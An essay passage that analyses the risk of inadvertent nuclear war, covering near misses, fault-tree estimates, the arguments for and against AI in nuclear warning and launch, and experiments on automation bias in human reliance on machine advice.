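The assumption that every near miss had the same *p* is plainly wrong, and a single crisis could account for most of the total risk. John F. Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even", according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016). Kennedy was guessing, and he meant war, which need not have gone nuclear. Suppose he was roughly right and the chance was 40 per cent, while nine other near misses had a chance of 0.1 per cent each. The chance of surviving all ten would be 59 per cent. Without the Cuban crisis it would be 99 per cent.

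In that example, adding or removing a dozen minor false alarms would hardly change the result. Historians would learn more about past danger by studying the one or two worst cases closely than by lengthening the list. A later Chatham House study does something like this on a small scale, comparing the 1983 incidents with the 1995 Norwegian rocket launch to see how the security environment affected decisions.

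### Cases missing from the count

The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that the known near misses are a biased and incomplete sample, because secrecy and embarrassment keep some hidden. In *The Conundrum of Close Calls*, Pauly and Sagan describe cases in which political instability threatened nuclear test sites and weapons. A list of false alarms would miss these cases too.

Hidden near misses would seem to imply a higher risk of war. If archives revealed 30 more, bringing the total from 10 to 40, and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the world would have run a risk of about 33 per cent rather than 10 per cent.

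But the longer list is also stronger evidence that *p* is low. With ten cases, survival was 2.6 times as likely at 1 per cent as at 10 per cent. With 40, it is about 45 times as likely, and someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should now be about 98 per cent confident in the lower one. Roughly speaking, survival is evidence only that the number of near misses multiplied by the danger of each is low. If there were four times as many near misses as people thought, the average one was probably less dangerous than they thought.

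This holds only if the hidden cases resemble the known ones, and they may not. Errors that a crew caught quietly in one room were probably less dangerous than those that sent fighters into the air, so we learn little about a serious alarm by adding them. But the cases that governments have the strongest motive to hide may be the worst.

Bennett suggests that a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk. It would give a lower bound on the number of close calls, since there have presumably been more than anyone can find in public sources. But that count isn't enough to bound the risk itself, because a thousand alarms with no realistic path to launch could add up to less danger than the Cuban missile crisis.

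Counts over time can also mislead, because they depend on how many errors people report. Suppose a warning centre has 16 serious errors in each of two decades. In the first, officers report four. In the second, they report 12, because a new commander has promised not to punish anyone who reports a mistake. The recorded count has tripled, but the centre is no more dangerous than before. It is probably safer, since engineers can now work on eight more faults.

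NORAD kept no records of its computer faults before June 1980, so any list that began that month would have shown a sudden rise even if the equipment had stayed the same. A partial check is to look separately at events that are hard to hide, such as aircraft taking off. If those stay level while reports of less visible errors rise, better reporting is the more likely explanation for the increase.

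### A fault tree of inadvertent war

Another approach is to estimate the probability of each step from alarm to launch and multiply them. Engineers do this for nuclear reactors, and the engineer Martin Hellman has long argued for doing it with nuclear deterrence. He acknowledges that deterrence is harder to analyze this way because a crisis can be anywhere between mild and desperate, while a cooling pump either works or fails.

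The most detailed public attempt is by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They define inadvertent war as one in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Their fault tree works backwards from that outcome through the conditions that would produce it.

In calm times, a false alarm leads to a launch only if it is serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers promote it to a missile attack conference with the president, and the leader orders the launch. In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor can also be enough if nobody resolves it before time runs out. The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country, but this adds little to the risk.

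The crisis path rests on Blair's description of how NORAD once weighed evidence. Satellites, radars and strategic intelligence counted equally, and any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence already pointed to war, one false alarm from a satellite or radar could be enough to reach that level. An intelligence summary that overstated the danger, whether an analyst or an LLM wrote it, would therefore have removed one of the two checks before the alarm began.

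| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | The Cuban crisis and a few lesser alerts |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban crisis |
| Alarms that need a display conference | 43–255 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–83 |
| Alarms that reach a threat assessment conference | 0 or 2 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–83 |
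| Average time to resolve an alarm | 1–6 minutes | Earlier models |
| American decision time in calm conditions | 8–22.5 minutes for land-based missiles; 0–2.5 for submarine-launched ones | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches in calm times | Uncertain, averaging one in three | One case, in 1995 |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the risk for each draw. The median was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean 2 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent, so the top of that range is 350 times the bottom. When they assumed in a second version that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

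About half of the mean risk in the main version therefore comes from crises. With these inputs, the average time spent in crisis is only about 14 hours a year, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary hour.

### What drives the result

Decision time is one of the most influential inputs. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance of an alarm remaining unresolved falls steadily over time. If alarms take 3.5 minutes to resolve on average, about 3 in 4 will still be unresolved after one minute, but only about 1 in 70 after 15 minutes. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the apparent attack comes from land or from a nearby submarine, which would leave less time to decide. Barrett and colleagues had no good data on the share of alarms of each type, so they let it range from 0 to 100 per cent.

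The chance that a leader launches is in effect a measure of how far he would trust the warning, and no other input to the model rests on less evidence. The model uses a standard formula for events that have never happened, in which the average estimate of the chance of failure after *n* opportunities without one is 1 in *n* + 2. The Norwegian rocket is the only case available, so *n* is 1 and the estimate is one in three. That may be far too high for a president who hears of an attack when there is no international crisis, but no experience shows what the right figure is.

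The same formula gives the chance that an alarm is promoted to a missile attack conference. If a country has two serious alarms a year for 37 years and none reaches the president, the formula gives the next alarm a 1 in 76 chance of doing so, or 2.6 per cent a year for two alarms. With one alarm a year, the chance is 1 in 39, which is also 2.6 per cent a year. Halving the number of alarms barely changes the annual risk because the country has also had half as many chances to show that its checks work. In the full model, fewer alarms do reduce the risk, but by less than one would expect.

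Barrett and colleagues treat 1995 inconsistently. They count it as a case in which a leader considered launching, but estimate the chance of promotion to that stage as though no alarm had ever reached it. If Yeltsin did face that decision, promotion has happened once, and the formula's estimate for that step should roughly double. If Podvig's doubts are right and he didn't, the average chance of a launch in calm times rises from one in three to one in two, because the record then has no calm-time case of a leader considering a launch and deciding against it. Either correction raises the estimated risk, so in this model the estimate can go up even when a near miss is removed from the record.

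The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war does little to narrow the range of risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, is enough to reject an annual risk above about 8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 per cent. If the annual risk were 0.9 per cent, the model's median, the chance of avoiding such a war for the first 37 years would have been 72 per cent.

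Hellman's rough estimate is also about 1 per cent a year, which would mean a more than even chance of nuclear war over an 85-year life. This agreement provides less support than it seems to, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency partly from Hellman, and their figure covers only nuclear war caused by false alarms, while his covers every cause.

Perrow's theory suggests a more basic objection, since a fault tree can include only the failures somebody has thought of. The model also treats alarms as independent of each other and of the crisis around them, but the Cuban crisis helped cause the Moorestown alarm by giving other duties to the office that should have warned the radar crew. Barrett and colleagues accept that missing failures could make their total too low, though they think some of their inputs are too high. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett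 for RAND, also covers events that one country mistakes for a provocation rather than an attack, which the fault tree leaves out.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because many of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of the comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If only one did so, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. Podvig has proposed that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never pick a safe moment. If both countries did this half the time, the median would fall to 0.5 per cent. The submarine proposal does better in the model because it gives crews more time to discover that an alarm is false, including during a crisis, but it would require a way to verify where the submarines were.

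## The case for and against AI in nuclear warning and launch

A fault tree can estimate how often false alarms might lead to war over many years. When an alarm sounds, though, the officers on duty need to know how likely that alarm is to be real. This depends as much on how likely an attack was beforehand as on how accurate the sensors are.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be about one attack and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

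The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 999 here. In calm times the odds start at about a million to one against, so an alarm brings them to about a thousand to one against. If a crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack to 1 per cent, the odds start at 99 to 1 against, and the same alarm makes them about 10 to 1 in favour.

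A second sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 999 again, but only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| Situation when the alarm sounds | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| Calm, one sensor | 0.1% |
| Calm, two independent sensors agree | 50% |
| Calm, two sensors agree, but a tenth of each one's false alarms come from a shared fault | 1% |
| Calm, two sensors agree, but all their false alarms come from a shared fault | 0.1% |
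| Crisis, one sensor | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor, with false alarms ten times as common as in calm times | 50% |

A small fault shared by two sensors removes most of the benefit of having the second. Software that combined the data from both could therefore make warning worse overall, even if it interpreted each sensor's data better than today's programs do.

Better software would still help. If machine learning cut false alarms to a tenth, the single sensor in the example would give one about every 27 years instead of every three, but each alarm in calm times would still be 99 per cent likely to be false.

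In a crisis, a leader's judgement of whether an alarm is real depends mostly on how likely he already thought an attack was. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times as likely to sound on a day with an attack as on a day without one, and an LLM's summary of troop movements persuades a president that the chance of an attack that day is 1 per cent when it is really 1 in 10,000. If the alarm sounded, he would think it 91 per cent likely to be real, when the true figure would be 9 per cent.

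### More time and fewer mistakes

The most common argument for AI is that it would give leaders more time to decide. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports that Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made this argument in a January 2025 debate with Paul Scharre. Neither wanted a computer to decide on a launch. Mineiro argued that computers should classify missiles and compute their paths as fast as they can, because every minute spent working out what is happening leaves less time to decide what to do.

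In Blair's timeline, crews have about three minutes to assess a launch, so faster software could save at most that much time. It could do little to speed up detection by ground radar, which has to wait for the missile to climb into view. But saving all three minutes would lengthen the president's time to decide from about seven minutes to ten. If false alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, the middle of the range Barrett and colleagues used, the share still unresolved at the deadline would fall from about 14 per cent to 6 per cent.

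The benefit of extra time depends on leaders using it to think, and there are other ways to provide it. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, suggests more mobile command posts, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so that the president could stay aloft longer. If a change of aircraft might also provide the three minutes, it would be odd to accept a new source of error from AI to gain them. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no American process for comparing AI with such alternatives, and the workshop report recommends creating one.

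Combining intelligence over days or weeks is a stronger use for AI. O'Brien gives the example of the Aleksandrovsk, a Soviet cargo ship. American intelligence photographed it in 1962 at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba, but CIA analysts didn't connect the pictures until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads had reached the island. Software that matched ships across photographs might have given them this evidence in time. The example benefits from hindsight, since the software would also have flagged many innocent ships. News of the warheads could also have made an early strike look more urgent as well as more dangerous. But analysts would have had days to check the match.

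Some governments want to connect AI systems to nuclear command. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across the armed forces relies on AI to organise and analyse the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications.

AI might also make fewer mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, note that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Doing both at once is hard because raising any detector's alert threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more real attacks. To reduce both, the software has to use information in the data that older programs did not use, such as how a plume's brightness changes as a missile climbs. Machine learning is often good at this when it has enough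 examples.

Horowitz adds, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes, so relying on them less could improve performance. That is true of the work that software takes over, but the officers who remain have the harder job of supervising it, and they get bored. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, think it unrealistic to expect somebody to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly recognise its one failure.

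Horowitz also thinks critics assume too much incompetence in the military. He argues that armed forces want their weapons to work and test them, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. This is a fair reply to predictions that generals will hand launch decisions to a chatbot. It is less convincing about ordinary defects, such as those the Air Force tolerated in NORAD's computers and the Army tolerated in the Patriot missile system.

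### An automatic American response

In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (August 2019), Lowther and McGiffin, who both taught nuclear strategy to American officers, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time to decide how to respond to an attack, perhaps to six minutes. They wrote that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose a response from options the president had approved in advance, and order it. They argued that an adversary could then not hope to win by killing or confusing the president.

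Lowther and McGiffin considered three other options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and strike back later. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. It could also station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they too had only minutes to decide and might agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in all three, and they said that choosing their fourth option mattered less to them than getting people to face the problem. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) admitted that the title of their earlier article was meant to be provocative and that most of the reaction was critical.

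*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), by the same two men, gives more detail. Soon after an election, the president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response by itself. A president could switch to automatic during a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before any data passed to the next stage, and people would step in if they disagreed.

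The planning session is a good idea even without the rest of the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the regular exercises, so a president could face the decision for the first time in a real crisis. A president would probably choose better over several hours in a quiet January than in seven minutes during a crisis.

O'Brien disputes that the danger is new. A hypersonic glider takes longer to travel between continents than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would have more warning, though it would be harder to tell where the warhead was going. Submarines off the American coast could already have fired cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. His strongest point is that the missile submarines already at sea would survive a strike on the capital. Depp and Scharre likewise prefer to strengthen the forces that would survive an attack.

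Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the response. But the design also requires a judgment about whether an attack is happening, and in automatic mode software alone would make it. All six false alarms described earlier were errors in that judgment. By Hoffman's account, Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system would respond to missiles in flight, so it could retaliate for an attack that never took place.

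Requiring algorithms to agree helps less than it seems to, because if they all process the same infrared data, a reflection unlike any in their training data could make them all give a false alarm. In the worked example, two independent sensors would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of triggering a false launch during 30 days on automatic. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared fault, the chance would be 3 in 1,000. Depp and Scharre raise the possibility of requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and different training data, which would be a better safeguard. Calling in people when the algorithms disagree also brings back the deadline that the system was supposed to remove, in the ambiguous cases where people most need time.

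Lowther and McGiffin defend layered safeguards by citing about three dozen American nuclear weapons accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In one of those accidents, at Goldsboro, the break-up of a single aircraft defeated every important safeguard except a switch.

Other countries may find an automatic response more attractive than the United States does. Horowitz expects states to take more risks with automation if they doubt their forces would survive a first strike, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples. Such states would probably also have fewer sensors to check whether an alarm is real.

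### Failure in unfamiliar conditions

Scharre's main objection in the 2025 debate was that nobody has the data to train such a system, and he asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Self-driving cars have learned from vast amounts of real traffic and still sometimes drive into parked fire engines. Designers of a nuclear warning system would have to rely on simulated attacks, as Horowitz also notes, and any mistaken assumption in the simulation would carry over into the software.

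This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Satellites record thousands of real launches a year, so there is plenty of data for training a classifier to recognise a missile's plume, as Lowther and McGiffin say. There is no data on what a mass attack looks like, or on how an adversary's forces behave in the last hour before one. A classifier can therefore identify a single missile and its heading mostly from examples like those it was trained on, but it has to extrapolate to report that an attack is under way.

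Scharre worries most about a system that performs well for years in peacetime and then fails in the first real crisis, when submarines leave port, aircraft disperse, and armies jam radars. O'Brien adds that an adversary may feed sensors false data beforehand and attack satellites and communication links once fighting starts. War therefore differs from the board game Go, which Lowther and McGiffin mentioned as a game software had mastered, because Go players can always see where every piece is.

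Ten years without a false alarm would show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that the daily rate of false alarms was below about 1 in 1,200 under conditions like those of the ten years. If false alarms became ten times as common in a crisis, an alarm that everyone believed was 91 per cent likely to be real would be only 50 per cent likely to be real. The good record would make this worse, because the crew would have stopped checking by then.

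In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) also sees the gap between peacetime and crisis data as a key problem, though she thinks AI in early warning could reduce danger if it gives leaders more time.

Scharre says that humans can respond flexibly to something new and AI can't. This is too sweeping as a general claim about current models, but it is a reasonable worry about a classifier that has learned one narrow task. The best reply is that people haven't seen a nuclear attack either, and that older software also failed in unfamiliar conditions, as the moonrise at Thule showed. People's record is also mixed. Slemon and Petrov reasoned well from outside knowledge, but the operators at Moorestown mistook a test tape and a passing satellite for a missile.

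Critics also object that machine learning is opaque. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that such a system can offer correlations but not causes, so it could not give an officer a useful explanation of why it had reported an attack. Designers can reduce this problem by making the software report only what it has detected. In an example from Depp and Scharre, a program that recognises missiles being fuelled could display "fueling", which invites an analyst to look further, rather than "preparing to launch", a conclusion the program may have no basis for.

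Hacking differs from accidental failure because an intruder chooses which errors to cause. Two sensors that rarely fail together by accident could fail together if someone tampered with the software that reads them. A state that faked an attack on another would risk retaliation, so it would have more reason to hide a real attack than to fake one. A third party might be more willing to fake one. Reiner (2025), in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, reports research suggesting that AI is temporarily helping defenders more than attackers in cyberspace, but still expects new vulnerabilities if governments put the latest models into nuclear command.

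Finally, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* warns that human control may exist only in name if a leader has only the software's recommendation to rely on. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop also feared that crews who had relied on AI for years would lose their skills and might panic if it failed.

Horowitz thinks people usually trust a new technology too much at first, too little after some accidents, and about the right amount once it matures. He suggests that slightly too little trust could be a useful precaution in missile warning. This pattern is plausible for drones, which crews use every day. But nuclear warning crews could learn from experience only how often the software gives a false alarm, not how well it detects a mass attack, so they might never reach the right level of trust.

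### What AI would have needed to know in 1979 and 1983

Both sides illustrate their arguments with the same Cold War false alarms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday* cites the era's computer errors as a warning about automated command. Supporters of AI can answer that crude software caused those errors and better software would avoid them. Which argument is right depends on what information the AI would have had.

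According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI that combined all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have taken the NORAD alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. The alarm came from a training tape, and the paper argues that a realistic tape contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce, so only someone who could look beyond the sensors would know the alarm was false.

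That is right for an AI placed after NORAD's computers, which would have received the same false picture as the crew. But an AI with the direct sensor feeds that other command posts had could have noticed the error faster than the officers there did. Knowing that engineers were testing software that morning would also have helped, and somebody could have entered that in a log.

A simple program without machine learning could have caught the 1979 false alarm by comparing the display with the direct feeds, and NORAD added similar checks after the alarms of 1980. The 1979 case is therefore good evidence for keeping a separate feed, but it gives little evidence about whether AI should read it.

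The Soviet alarm of 1983 is a harder case. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because five missiles were too few for an American attack. An AI could have recognised the false alarm in at least four ways, each requiring different knowledge.

| What the AI would have needed | Whether it could have had it in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Examples of sunlight reflecting off high clouds at that angle | Probably not, since the network was new and the alignment unusual |
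| An estimate of how far to trust its own sensor | Only if its designers had admitted that the network was unproven; the real computer rated the alert as highly reliable |
| An idea of what an American first strike would look like | Yes, if someone had included it; Petrov had learned it in training |
| A view from another sensor | Only after several minutes, when missiles would have risen above the radar's horizon |

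The first row supports Scharre's argument, because the event fell outside any data the system could have learned from. The third row supports the opposing argument, because what Petrov knew about first strikes was simple and not secret, and it would have appeared many times in a modern language model's training data.

Petrov's reasoning can also be put into numbers. If the tension that autumn had made the chance of an attack that night one in a thousand, an alarm from the example's sensor would have been about 50 per cent likely to be real. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while every false alarm would look that small, that probability falls to 1 per cent. A programmer could easily include this adjustment, but applying it automatically would be dangerous because an adversary who knew about it could begin a real attack with five missiles.

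Depp and Scharre use Petrov to show that machines lack the context that people have. But Petrov told BBC News that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended on which officer was on duty, even though the Soviet system had a human in the loop. This supports using a consistent machine as much as it supports a human check. It also suggests that Petrov acted differently because of his training and his doubts about the satellites, both of which commanders could have given to every officer.

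### AI for maintenance but not for launch

Most specialists take a position between banning AI and automating the response. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" as a summary of American policy. He wants AI throughout the system, including early warning, but insists that the president make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021 he suggested that the government promise this, and he recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea weird.

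Shanahan is more cautious. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research, but considers LLMs too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He also warns that AI agents, which can act on their own across networks, could behave unpredictably. Tests and exercises are necessary, he points out, but they can't settle whether a particular use of AI is safe, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

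One of the stricter proposals, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), calls for banning AI from making launch decisions, even with human oversight, and for banning or tightly limiting AI advice on nuclear strategy. Restricting advice would matter more in practice, because hardly anyone proposes letting AI launch missiles.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers criteria for identifying lower-risk uses of AI. Three of them are that people have time to review the output, that there is a clear way to judge whether the software works, and that operators can isolate it if it fails. The following is a rough application of these three criteria.

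| Use of AI | Time for review | Clear test of success | Easy to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which missile parts will fail | Days or weeks | Yes, by inspecting the part | Yes |
| Planning cruise missile routes in peacetime | Weeks | Partly, in simulation | Yes |
| Classifying launches from satellite data | A few minutes | For single launches, but not a mass attack | Only with a separate feed |
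| Advising a leader during a crisis | Minutes to days | No | Hardly, once the leader has heard it |
| Ordering a launch | None | No | No |

Early warning falls in the middle, which may be why specialists disagree about it. McGuire focuses on better detection, and Scharre on the lack of examples of an attack.

Uses of AI that each look safe could together pose a risk. Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, identified 99 American NC3 systems from public sources and judged that about 39 per cent could plausibly use deep learning, a form of machine learning. Most of their examples were radios and signal processors. They estimated that this could mean more than 93 systems in all, though no designer had told them of plans to use it. If each of 93 systems had a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of error, and the errors were independent,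 at least one system would go wrong on about 9 per cent of days. Most of these errors would be harmless, but crews would need to identify the ones that were not.

### Safety rules from nuclear power

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging AI in nuclear command the way regulators judge nuclear reactors. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features. After a major study in 1975 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they increasingly estimated the probability of each path to an accident and set targets for the result. By 1986 their benchmark was less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. The regulator compares this approach to requiring a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying whether a cord or an automatic device opens it.

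Saltini and Pan suggest capping the probability of an accidental nuclear launch at a level such as one in ten million per year. They say promises to keep a human in the loop offer an illusion of safety unless someone shows that the whole system stays below such a limit.

The calculation could use an event tree, which starts from one failure and follows what could happen next. Suppose an AI system generates false threat data once a year. Automatic checks miss the error one time in 1,000, officers who compare it with the original data miss it one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning launches one time in 10. The risk is 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million a year, which is ten times the ceiling. If the officers can see only the AI's own display, they can't catch the error, and the risk rises to one in 10,000 a year. The tree gives an estimate of how much a human in the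 loop reduces the risk, which a promise of human control does not provide.

Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and they would also keep several layers of safeguards. The median estimate by Barrett and colleagues for inadvertent war, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times the proposed ceiling, and their model assumed no machine learning. Either that estimate is far too high, or existing systems would exceed the ceiling even without AI. The decades without an accidental launch are too few to show which is true.

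Governments would also find it hard to check each other's figures. Saltini and Pan prefer shared safety goals to detailed rules partly because rules about software are hard to verify, but a rival's claim to have met a one-in-ten-million target would be at least as hard to verify. They accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but argue that trying would still show how little the present promises guarantee.

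Their other suggested goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, is easier to work with because it requires only a comparison. Engineers could run the same event tree for a warning centre without a new classifier, with the classifier, and with the classifier plus a radar feed it does not process. They could tell which arrangement was safest even if all three risk estimates were wrong by a factor of a hundred, provided the errors affected each estimate in roughly the same way.

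## Experiments on how people rely on AI advice

In the event tree for a nuclear warning centre, officers who compare a false warning with the original data are assumed to miss the error one time in 100. In one flight-simulator experiment, students who had accurate instruments followed a computer's wrong instructions about two times in three. If officers missed errors as often, the risk calculated from the event tree would be 65 times as high.

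The students in these experiments aren't warning crews, and results vary a good deal between experiments. But researchers can decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, which nobody can do in a real accident, and then count how many people follow its advice.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) distinguished two errors that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction despite better evidence. A warning crew would make an omission error by overlooking an attack that the software had missed, and a commission error by passing on a false alarm that the raw data contradicted.

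The 80 students in the experiment flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges were always right. In 100 events, the aid failed to make an announcement six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

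Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed them all.

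Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid had a better total score than those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. If each of those 12 had counted twice as much as an ordinary event, the aid would have done more harm than good. In nuclear warning, one false alarm could matter more than every other event in a crew's career, so a better average score is a weak reason to use such an aid.

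The students also underestimated the aid's reliability. They put it at about 81 per cent for announcing events and 82 per cent for giving correct instructions, when it was 94 per cent for both. A survey of their opinions would therefore have suggested that they trusted the aid too little, even though they relied on it too much in practice. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

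### A second person and other remedies

Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students beforehand that they must check the aid against the instruments.

Students who were taught about the two errors followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The teaching did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because they had no instruction to check in those cases.

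Skitka's result suggests that adding another officer may not make a warning centre safer. But the second student in the experiment was looking at the same screen as the first, and was also busy with a sheet of multiplication problems. The officers at other command posts who spotted NORAD's errors in 1979 and 1980 had their own sensor data. A second source of data may help much more than a second person, and Skitka tested only the effect of a second person.

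Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, though careful people may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs they would expect from a problem when those signs had not appeared. The crew of the Vincennes, who reported a climbing airliner as descending, may have made a similar mistake.

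### How reliance changes with experience of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, each with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

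In most rounds, participants then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the advice was right half the time, at random, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. They scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25 per cent for people further up the scale, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the highest scores.

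The rise and fall fits the theory, but the 16 per cent figure for the top of the scale is shaky. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted.

Half the advice was good, so changing an answer also does not necessarily mean trusting the AI too much. Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence. Among them, those with more AI background were better at telling when to follow the AI, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

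The task was hard for most people. The average practice score was 53 per cent, and guessing would have given 50. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow an adviser who supposedly can. An experienced radar operator would have less reason to do so, so the rates in this experiment are probably weak evidence of how experienced operators would behave.

### West Point cadets

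In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

When the AI was wrong in an easier round, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians did to what they had been told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser, whether human or AI, and in 4.6 per cent with one still in testing. The civilians' two rates were almost equal.

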